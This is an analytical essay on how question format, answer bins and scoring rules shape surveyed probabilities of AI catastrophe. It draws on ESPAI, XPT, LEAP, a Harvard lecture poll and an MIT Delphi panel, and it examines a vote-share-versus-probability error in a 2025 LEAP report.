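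In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled the information each participant saw, so every question had a correct answer and they could measure how much the method of asking mattered. Ordinary people's intuitions could be highly accurate, but this depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them. Participants were more accurate when they drew a whole distribution with a graphical tool than when they answered direct questions about its features. People with good judgement may therefore still give bad numbers when the form of the question doesn't suit them.

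### Numbers used as words

Sometimes a percentage isn't an estimate. The best-studied case is 50%. Suspiciously many people write 50 in surveys with an open-ended answer box. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues argued in 2000 that many of them are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and mean that they have no idea. The researchers found fewer such answers when respondents could see a scale from 0 to 100%.

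The ESPAI extinction questions had an open answer box, so this problem could affect them. A surplus of 50s raises the mean, but it affects the median only if the people who gave them would otherwise have answered below it.

Organisers can also tell respondents what the number means. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means "equally likely as unlikely". This is a sensible precaution, but respondents with no view still need a way to say so.

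Other numbers can work the same way. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Karger told a similar story about Lina Khan. While she was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she was optimistic and that the chance was not zero, then offered "maybe like 15%". This makes sense as a statement of optimism, but it is five times the median probability of human extinction given by the XPT's AI experts.

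An organiser of a poll described in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* had the same problem. When the poll asked for a probability of extinction, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing AI as an existential risk. The organiser preferred to ask people what might cause human extinction and count how many mentioned AI. Both methods usually showed similar trends over time, which gives some support to using probability questions to track change.

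### Grace's replies

The median among graduates went from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the format changed, so the AI researchers' 5% might change in the same way. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for thinking this is unlikely to be a big issue.

The first is that somebody thinking of a tiny number would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. We can roughly test this with the graduates' answers. If everyone who gave a tiny answer in the follow-up had typed 0% or 1% the first time, at least half of the first answers would have been 0% or 1%, and a median of 5% would have been nearly impossible. So, if the same people answered both times, some of them typed larger numbers first and gave tiny ones later. We can't tell from the medians whether a handful of people did this or hundreds.

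Grace's reasoning works for someone who has a tiny number in mind and needs to round it, but not for someone who starts with the thought "unlikely, but not impossible" and looks for a percentage to match. For the second person, 5% is a natural choice, as 15% was for Khan.

Grace does allow that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and points out that this hardly matters for the headline figures. That is correct. Replacing every 1% with zero would leave the ESPAI medians unchanged and lower the means by at most half a point. (It would matter a great deal for an average of log-odds.)

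Grace also argues that if 5% means less than 1%, higher answers would need reinterpreting too, with 10% perhaps meaning less than 2%. Many researchers gave answers of 10%, 50% or the like, and it would be strange if they all meant something minuscule. This is a strong argument against a shared distortion of the required size, and the log-odds fit supports it. The shift that turns the graduates' 5% into 1 in 15 million would also mean that a researcher who answers 90% believes the risk is 1 in 88,000.

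The argument is weaker against the possibility that the researchers with high answers mean them but some of those who answered 5% don't. Grace thinks it would be odd if the true distribution had many entries above 10% and few around 5%. But in the Rethink Priorities survey, the most common answer was near 1% and at least half of the answers were around 15% or more, so a group with many high answers can also have a large cluster of much lower ones.

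Grace also objects that the effect is extreme and surprising and that, as far as Grace knew, only one study had observed it. This is a fair reason not to apply the factor of 750,000 to anyone else. Although the institute's follow-up came from the same researchers and also surveyed the public, it used different examples and confirmed that the choice of examples changes some people's answers. This suggests that the direction of the effect is real and that its size depends on the list of examples.

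Grace adds that even if the effect were widespread, we still wouldn't know whether the lower answers were more reliable. That is right, and some respondents' tendency to pick the bottom of the list is a good reason to doubt the lower answers. But this doesn't justify reading the percentages literally. Anyone who uses 5% as the researchers' credence still needs a reason to prefer the percentage format, other than that it is the usual one.

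I think the last reply is the least convincing. According to this reply, if examples of other improbable events really lower people's estimates, people who think harder about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they should come across such examples. But ESPAI respondents who had given a lot of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had given little. One problem with this argument is that people who decide a risk is negligible tend to stop thinking about it, so those who have thought a lot about AI risk include a disproportionate number of worried people. People can also read about AI without comparing the risk of extinction with that of lightning. And both groups answered in the same format, so if the format inflates everybody's answers, comparing the groups can't reveal it.

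Together, the replies make it very unlikely that most researchers who answered 5% or more had credences of one in a million. The median credence could still be several times lower than 5%, because that would require fairly few people to be using 5% loosely.

### Whether experts would do the same

The form of a question affects AI researchers' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 ESPAI, whose organisers asked about the timing of future events in two ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% probability. The other asked for the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both versions ask about points on the same curve, but the researchers' answers to the two were not consistent, and it was unclear from the forecasting literature which version gives more accurate answers. This evidence is about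 dates, so it doesn't show how researchers would respond to "1 in X".

The effect is probably smaller for the XPT's participants than for the public. Many of the experts already had settled views about these risks, and superforecasters have practice with probabilities. Superforecasters also typed very small percentages without any list to prompt them, including a median of 0.0001% for extinction by AI by 2030. But the effect on the public was nearly a millionfold, so a much smaller effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, their median of 3% would become 1 in 33,000.

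As of September 2024 the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, though Karger said it might. A year earlier it had planned related work. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023), writing with the institute, observed that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. If that happens with extinction, asking about it raises the answer in any format. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can tell tiny probabilities apart without contradicting themselves, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the truth is known. It was also testing new ways of asking about tiny probabilities, and raised the option of asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike.

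Stan Pinsent, a reader of the plan, suggested prioritizing the likely direction of the errors. Pinsent expected people to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% far more often than the reverse, because they so rarely think about events as unlikely as the latter. Pinsent also proposed asking first for the order of magnitude (for example, whether the chance is 1–10% or 0.1–1%) and then for a more exact figure. That would let respondents give small numbers without seeing a list of lottery and lightning-strike odds they could copy.

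By the time of the interview, a larger experiment on low and middling probabilities, led by Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov, had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers about rare events than others, but Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up. Such experiments use events with known frequencies, such as lightning strikes, so they can show which format produces more accurate answers about those events. Applying the result to AI extinction requires assuming that people use numbers in the same way when no frequency exists.

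The institute could easily test this directly on specialists. It has run a standing panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025, and could randomly assign the panel's members to the four versions of the question in the table above. It could also ask each member whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than a few named rare events, a check that wouldn't depend on either format.

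## Answers given in bins: a Delphi panel and a Harvard audience

Some surveys ask people to choose from a list of ranges, or *bins*, instead of typing a number. Two studies published in 2026 used bins in different ways. At Harvard, audience members chose a bin for the probability of one event. In a larger study of AI experts, the bins were levels of harm, and the experts gave a probability for each level.

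The Harvard answers come from a public lecture in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also co-wrote the paper about the survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended; 129 answered before the talk, 113 answered afterwards, and the organisers could match 89 who did both. Attendees answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

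| Bin | Label shown to respondents | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | more likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | near certain | 97.5% |

Among the 89, the median answer was in the 40–60% bin before the talk and in the 60–80% bin afterwards. To calculate a mean, the organisers replaced each answer with the midpoint of its bin. The mean was 50.5% before and 56.9% after.

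### What a bin records

An answer of "40–60%", taken literally, means that the person's credence is somewhere in that range. We can therefore calculate the share of people above a bin edge without further assumptions. Of the 89 people, 57% had a credence of at least 40% before the talk, and 65% did afterwards. To calculate the mean, we have to assume that the credences in each bin average to its midpoint, or that the errors in different bins cancel.

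The widest bins span 20 points, so nobody's credence was more than 10 points from the midpoint of their bin. The mean credence before the talk was therefore between 40.5% and 60.5%. The paper's text doesn't give the number of people in each bin, but an invented set of 89 answers can fit the published mean, median and share above 40%. This set has 9, 14, 15, 14, 12, 13 and 12 people in the bins, from lowest to highest.

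| Number used for each bin | Mean |
|---|---|
| Lower edge | 43.0% |
| Geometric midpoint | 49.3% |
| Ordinary midpoint | 50.5% |
| Upper edge | 58.0% |

The geometric midpoint of a bin is the square root of the product of its two edges, so the 5–20% bin has a geometric midpoint of 10%. It is the natural middle for someone who thinks in ratios. Using it would lower the real Harvard mean by at most 2.5 points, because a bin's two midpoints never differ by more than that.

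The choice of midpoint therefore matters little for this audience but would matter a lot for a more sceptical one. If everyone in a group had a credence of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI, they would all choose the lowest bin, and the mean of midpoints would be 2.5%, more than six times too high.

The labels also make the answers harder to interpret. Some respondents may choose "roughly a coin flip" to express having no idea, as people do when they type 50%. Others may choose "unlikely" because the word fits, without checking whether their credence is between 5% and 20%.

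### The change after the talk

The mean rose by 6.4 points. Treating this as the average amount by which people changed their minds requires adding up changes from different starting probabilities. Moves from 5% to 10% and from 50% to 55% are both 5 points, but the first doubles the person's credence and the second raises it by a tenth. In odds, the first is a factor of 2.1 and the second a factor of 1.2. Percentage points are the only scale discussed so far on which the two moves are equal.

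Using midpoints makes this choice implicitly. Moving from the lowest bin to the next counts as 10 points, and moving from "coin flip" to "more likely than not" counts as 20. But the first move is larger in odds, a factor of 5.6 compared with 2.3. The size of a one-bin move in points is also unknown. A move from the 20–40% bin to the 40–60% bin could be from 39% to 41% or from 21% to 59%.

Counting the people who changed bins avoids these problems. Of the 89, 29 moved to a higher bin, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same bin. This count compares each person only with their own earlier answer, so the 29 became more confident of catastrophe even if they each use percentages differently. We can conclude less about the 54, because someone who went from 41% to 59% would have stayed in the same bin.

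The paper tests the change with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size and so depends on the midpoints. A sign test uses only the directions. If people who changed bins were equally likely to move up or down, at least 29 of the 35 would move up about once in 17,000 times. The paper also reports that the data are 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting rate of upward moves as under an even split. Personal distortion doesn't change this ratio or the sign test, because both depend only on how many people moved up (29) and down (6).

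It doesn't hold if the talk changed how people use the bins. After an hour of hearing about extinction, people may find "very likely" a more ordinary thing to say, and the paper mentions that respondents may have felt social pressure to give higher answers. Also, 40 people answered only the first survey. If many of them left unpersuaded, the matched group's results overstate the effect on the whole audience.

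The paper also finds that people who knew less about the subject shifted more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The groups rank in the same order by counts as by means, so the finding holds as a claim about how many people moved. Whether newcomers also moved further depends on the scale. The reversal among self-described experts depends on two people.

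### Comparing the audience with AI researchers

The paper compares the audience's answers before the talk with those of AI Impacts' researchers, whose median was 5% and mean 16.2%, and calls the audience's considerably higher. Using bin midpoints doesn't undermine this comparison, because even if everybody's credence was at the bottom of their bin, the audience's mean was at least 40.5%.

Taking the answers literally is a bigger assumption here, because the researchers typed a number and the audience chose a labelled range. The difference in format also makes it hard to defend assuming that both groups distorted their answers in the same way. One comparison still holds if everyone treats an event and its complement symmetrically. After the talk, at least 45 of the 89 audience members chose a bin above 60%, so at least a narrow majority thought catastrophe more likely than not, while at least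 three-quarters of the researchers thought it less likely than not. The same comparison isn't possible before the talk, because the audience's median was in the one bin that straddles 50%. Splitting that bin at 50% would have made it possible.

The two groups also answered different questions. Let E be extinction or disempowerment by AI, and U the assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The researchers gave P(E), and the audience was asked for P(E given U). These are related by

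P(E) = P(U) × P(E given U) + P(not U) × P(E given not U),

so P(E given U) can be at most P(E)/P(U). A researcher at 5% could coherently have answered 50% at Harvard, but only by thinking there is at most a 10% chance that companies go unimpeded. A researcher who puts that chance at 80% could have gone no higher than 6.25%. The extra assumption can therefore explain the whole gap only for people who strongly expect outside intervention. Self-selection is probably more important, since these were people who chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. The paper lists both explanations, along with the bins and the two years between the surveys.

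### A panel of 272 experts

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, including AI-assisted weapons, discrimination and environmental harm. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

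For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. The definitions covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. Two of them are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
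|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none to minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The published probability of catastrophe is the mean number of points that experts gave to the top level. Under business as usual, it was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

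That claim is about means, but it is easy to mistake for a claim about most experts. *AI Priority Risk View*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's own ranking page, describes its bars as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic", but experts did not have to choose a single level. A mean of 20% could come from everyone giving that level 20 points, or from a fifth of the panel giving it all 100 and the rest giving it none. The mean for environmental harm was 17%, according to PPC Land, and 34 experts claimed expertise in it. As few as three of them could have given 10 points or more, if those three gave 100 and the other 31 gave just under 10. The real number is surely higher. Since the data are public, anyone can replace the headline with a count of the experts who gave 10 points or more for each risk.

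The format also matters, because an expert with no idea who spreads the points evenly gives 20% to catastrophe, twice the 10% line. Saeri and colleagues call that line a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. Sampling error could too, since the 95% interval for false information, whose mean was 12.8%, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

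Adding the risks together would be a mistake because the categories overlap, and one disaster could count under several of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, assuming the risks were independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning not to combine the figures.

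### A million deaths or $100 billion

A catastrophe in this study can be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or something comparable such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible. An answer of 20% is therefore the probability that *at least one* of these happens. This is meaningful, but the probability of any one of them, such as a million deaths, could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

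Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". But the experts' figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is only an upper limit on their mean probability of a million deaths from that source, because deaths are only one way to reach the top level.

The experts' comments suggest that the monetary threshold mattered a lot. One wrote that cyberattacks "already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating". Another pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 losing a year's work would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing future. Several gave the threshold as $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, losses from ordinary fraud could add up to a "catastrophe"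 without any single catastrophic event.

Other experts may have had a single disaster in mind, in which case the mean combines answers to different questions. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The same is true of five years of losses at a little over $10 billion a year. One expert asked which level to use in that case.

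This also weakens a comparison in the press release, where Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said that a 10% risk of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That would be true if the catastrophe were a million deaths. It is much less clear that any industry treats a 10% chance of $100 billion in accumulated losses, spread over the world economy, as intolerable.

The XPT offers a rough check, because it defined catastrophe only by deaths. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But Saeri and colleagues note that their own threshold was much more lenient, at 1 million deaths against the XPT's 800 million. Because of this difference, and because the XPT figure is a median, the gap between 0.35% and the Delphi panel's 21.5% can't show how much of the panel's figure comes from financial losses.

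### Ranking the risks

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, not by the probability of catastrophe. They number the severity levels from 1 to 5 and average them, weighting each level by the points it received (MIT FutureTech, *Severity × Likelihood*).

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
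| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The levels are ordered, but the step from "minor" to "substantial" need not equal the step from "severe" to "catastrophic". Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 would preserve the order just as well. A ranking of means holds under every such numbering only if the higher-ranked risk stochastically dominates the lower one, meaning that it has at least as many points at or above every level. That condition fails at the top of this table, where dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean. Dangerous capabilities has more points on the highest level, so competitive dynamics must have more points at or above some lower level for the means to tie. A different numbering could therefore put either risk first.

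We could instead number the levels by money, using the geometric midpoint of each range, so that "severe" is $1 billion and "catastrophic" is $1 trillion. The expected loss is then about $215 billion for dangerous capabilities and $166 billion for competitive dynamics, and the four levels below "catastrophic" together contribute less than $1 billion to either. Ranking risks this way is almost the same as ranking them by probability of catastrophe. Environmental harm, at 17%, isn't in the published top five, but on this scale it overtakes false information.

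The five risks in the table have the highest mean severity, but Axios lists them as having the highest probabilities of catastrophe. Environmental harm and governance failure, which PPC Land puts at 14%, both have higher probabilities than false information.

Even with an agreed scale, the ranking partly compares different people's answers, because experts rated only risks in their own areas. A better test would take everyone who rated both of two risks and count how many gave more points for catastrophe to each. That count would stay the same even if each expert stretched or compressed the scale in their own way. The study includes one similar question, in which all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth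 by mean severity. These picks don't depend on how anyone uses numbers, but experts can be concerned about a risk without thinking it probable.

### With and without mitigations

Experts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe when they assumed pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues report that the largest reductions were for risks that started high, and they caution that such risks simply had more room to fall. Whether the pattern exists at all depends on the measure:

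| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7.0 | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5.0 | 29% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 5.8 | 45% |

With mitigation, the estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by many more percentage points than the probability from false information, but the two fell by about the same proportion. The drop in percentage points shows where mitigation prevents the most catastrophes, and the proportional drop shows how well it works on each risk.

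The direction of the change is better supported than its size, because the same experts rated both scenarios. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, and each drop was highly significant, although the Wilcoxon tests again used the numbered levels. Counting the experts who moved points out of the top level would avoid relying on the numbering. It is less clear what the experts were comparing, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations brief and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

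## A predicted vote share reported as a probability: the 2025 expert panel

A percentage in an expert survey is not always a probability. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) reported experts' predicted shares of a future vote as if they were probabilities. The question concerned the speed of AI progress rather than catastrophe, but the same mistake could occur in any survey of risk. For example, an organiser could ask researchers what share of their colleagues will believe in 2035 that AI threatens human survival, get an average answer of 30%, and report a 30% chance that AI threatens human survival.

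Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first round, in the summer of 2025, panellists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The descriptions also covered research, creative work and robots, but the parts about software give the flavour:

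- Slow progress: AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days.
- Rapid progress: no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI.

The organisers then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world will most closely mirror the rapid scenario.

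### What the number measures

The invariance test can't detect this mistake because vote shares and probabilities both have absolute scales. Both also run from 0 to 100% and add up to 100% over the three scenarios. Weight and length similarly both have ratio scales, but they are different quantities. A reader therefore has to know what the numbers measure before asking about their scale type.

In an election, for example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% confident that the candidate will win.

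Suppose Ann thinks there is a 51% chance that progress will be so dramatic that every panellist would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that progress will stop and none would. Dan is certain that 51% of panellists will choose "rapid" and 49% will choose "slow".

| | Ann | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that most panellists choose "rapid" | 51% | 100% |
| Mean forecast of the share choosing "rapid" | 51% | 51% |
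| Median forecast of the share choosing "rapid" | 100% | 51% |

Ann's mean forecast is 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%. Her median forecast is 100%, because she thinks a unanimous vote for "rapid" is more likely than not. If her credence fell from 51% to 49%, her mean forecast would fall by two percentage points, but her median forecast would fall from 100% to 0%.

Ann and Dan could both answer 51%, although only Ann is unsure what will happen. She is even certain that the share won't be 51%. We also can't tell from Dan's answer how likely he thinks rapid progress is, since he may expect the panel to split over how to read the descriptions.

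The words "what percentage" don't tell a panellist whether to give a mean or a median. A critic who writes under the name titotal pointed out that the best answer depends on how the organisers score it, and that LEAP uses squared error. If S is the eventual share and a is the answer, the expected squared error is

E[(S − a)²] = Var(S) + (E[S] − a)².

The variance of S doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer is the mean, E[S]. If the penalty were the absolute distance between a and S, the best answer would be the median. Ann should therefore answer 51% under LEAP's rule and 100% under the absolute-distance rule. titotal doubted that many panellists worked this out in the middle of a long survey. That seems right, since the scenario question alone filled three and a half pages.

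### When an expected share equals a probability

An expected share is always the probability of *something*. Suppose the panel has n members, and let qᵢ be a respondent's credence that member i will choose "rapid". Each member who does so adds 1/n to the share, so the expected share is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n.

A respondent's expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" is also the respondent's probability that a panellist drawn at random will choose "rapid". If the experts reported expected shares, it would have been correct to write that the average expert gives a 23% chance that a randomly drawn panellist will choose "rapid".

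Getting from a random panellist's choice to the state of the world requires an assumption about how well the panel will judge. Let p be a respondent's credence that rapid progress really will be the best match. Let h be the share of the panel that the respondent expects to choose "rapid" if it is the best match, and f the share if it isn't. Then

expected share = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

The expected share equals p exactly when p(1 − h) = (1 − p)f. This means that the votes "rapid" is expected to lose because panellists fail to recognise it must equal the votes it is expected to gain because panellists mistake another outcome for it. The condition holds for every p if the panel is always unanimous and right (h = 100%, f = 0%), and for at most one p otherwise.

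With h = 90% and f = 20%, for example, the expected share equals p only when p = 67%. When p is lower, the expected share is higher than p, so a respondent with a credence of 23% should predict a share of 36%. titotal used the same figures to show that the probability of the panel settling on "rapid" can also differ from the probability of rapid progress.

Running the formula backwards shows what an answer of 23% could mean:

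| Expected share if "rapid" is right | Expected share if it is wrong | Credence behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Each respondent has their own opinion of the panel, so the effect is like a personal distortion. The answers may not even rank respondents correctly. For example, someone who assumes the second row and answers 30% has a credence of 14%, while someone who assumes the last row and answers 20% has a credence of 27%.

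p is also not the probability that the rapid scenario comes true as described. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the confusion between shares and probabilities, also objected that the panellists had only three options. A panellist who expected far less progress than the "slow" description would still have to treat "slow" as the best match. Connacher Murphy, the lead author, agreed that the institute should keep the words "best matching" whenever it presented the results.

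### Why ask about a vote

The institute will be able to count how many panellists think progress by 2030 was "rapid", although nobody will be able to look up whether it was. Asking about the count makes a vague question scorable, so the organisers can reward accuracy. Murphy cited a 2017 paper by Witkowski and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Karger and colleagues as precedents for this kind of scoring, which relies on the wisdom of crowds.

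Ezra Karger gave a further reason. If a panellist will call the world of 2030 "rapid" whatever happens, their verdict is useless, but their prediction of what everyone else will say may still be informative, and a researcher can reward them for getting it right.

titotal replied that a single number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. It might also come from someone who thinks half the panel will choose "rapid" regardless of what AI can do.

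The appeal to crowds also supports less than the institute needed. A crowd's most common answer can be right even when many of its members are wrong. Suppose the panel's most common choice is always correct, but only 60% of members choose "rapid" when it is right, and 20% choose it when it is wrong. A respondent who thinks "rapid" has a 23% chance of being the best match should then give it a 23% chance of being the most common choice, but should expect it to get 29% of the votes on average. Trust in the crowd justifies using the probability that a scenario *wins* the vote as a substitute for the probability that it is the best match. Using the predicted share in the same way requires expecting near unanimity or errors that happen to cancel out.

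The XPT's organisers had asked people separately for their own probabilities and for their predictions of others' forecasts. titotal proposed something similar for LEAP, with three questions about each scenario: how likely the panellist thinks it is, how likely it is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would choose it if it came about. Answers to the first would show what the panellist believes. The institute could score the second in 2030, and the third for whichever scenario came about.

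A later panel vote can't settle forecasts of human extinction, because there would be no panel to vote if extinction happened. The XPT avoided this problem with reciprocal scoring, which doesn't require knowing the outcome.

### The correction

By early December 2025 the institute had changed the wording in the report and in its public announcement. In the new version, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

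Karger thought the error did not greatly affect the report's results. That is reasonable for the report as a whole, since this was one of 18 questions and each of the five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. The argument is less convincing for the 23% figure, which the institute's announcement had used to sum up what experts expect from AI in general.

The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't correct the answers of panellists who misread it. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question as asking for the probability that a scenario would win the most votes. Since the report originally presented vote shares as probabilities, other panellists probably confused the two as well. If half of them predicted a share of 30% and the other half gave a probability of 16%, the average would be 23%, which describes neither group's answers.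 Finding out how common the misreading was would require asking the panellists again, with the two questions side by side.

### Later surveys

The institute's researchers have since used the same scenarios with a better question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of 2030, and told them to allow for disagreement among the experts. The survey began in October 2025, before the criticism of LEAP appeared, so the criticism can't have prompted the change.

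Karger and colleagues describe the answers as each respondent's probability that the world "will end up in" a given scenario. This description still leaves out the panel, but the omission matters less than it did in 2025, because the description requires respondents to trust the panel's most common choice, which they can do even if they expect many panelists to disagree with it.

LEAP's own panellists answered a shortened version of this survey in February 2026, and the median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%. The 2025 figure of 23% is a mean of predicted vote shares, while the 2026 figure is a median of probabilities, so the difference does not show that experts had become slightly less confident of rapid progress. An expert who was certain both times that the vote would split 28–49–23 should have answered 23% in 2025 and 0% in 2026. The two figures may be close because many panellists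 treat the questions as interchangeable, though their opinions could also have changed in the meantime.

In April and May 2026 the organisers asked LEAP panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This question also depends on other people's judgement, but the answer is a probability and can't be converted into a predicted share of the panel. Someone who gives a majority an 80% chance could expect an average share anywhere from just over 40% to 90%. The low figure assumes that any majority would be narrow and that otherwise nobody would agree, while the high figure assumes that any majority would be unanimous and that otherwise the panel would split evenly.

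LEAP reached catastrophe itself in its ninth round, in May and June 2026. The organisers asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, first assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
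|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts are probabilities rather than predicted vote shares, but the usual limits on comparing probabilities still apply. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. If the reported numbers are read literally as credences, that is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio of the medians is 12.5. The institute also divided each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI. This figure also depends on the literal reading. If everyone reported the square root of their credence, the median share implied by their actual credences would be 44%.

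A reader who wants one overall probability of catastrophe has to weight each conditional figure by the probability of its scenario, and could again mistake a predicted vote share for that probability. Suppose an expert puts the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is 3.8%. But if the 23% was the expert's predicted vote share, and the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, the expert's credence in rapid progress is about 4% and the overall risk is 2.3%.

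## Using the probabilities in decisions: personal limits and expected deaths

To act on a probability of catastrophe, people have to compare it with something, such as the highest risk they would accept or the cost of reducing the risk. Comparing a person's estimate with their own limit can work even if everyone uses percentages differently. Multiplying the estimate by a number of lives to calculate expected deaths requires much stronger assumptions.

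### Risk against a personal limit

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, had this problem in mind when it surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the questions. In one, respondents chose a range for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. In the other, they chose a range for the highest level of catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leadership in AI.

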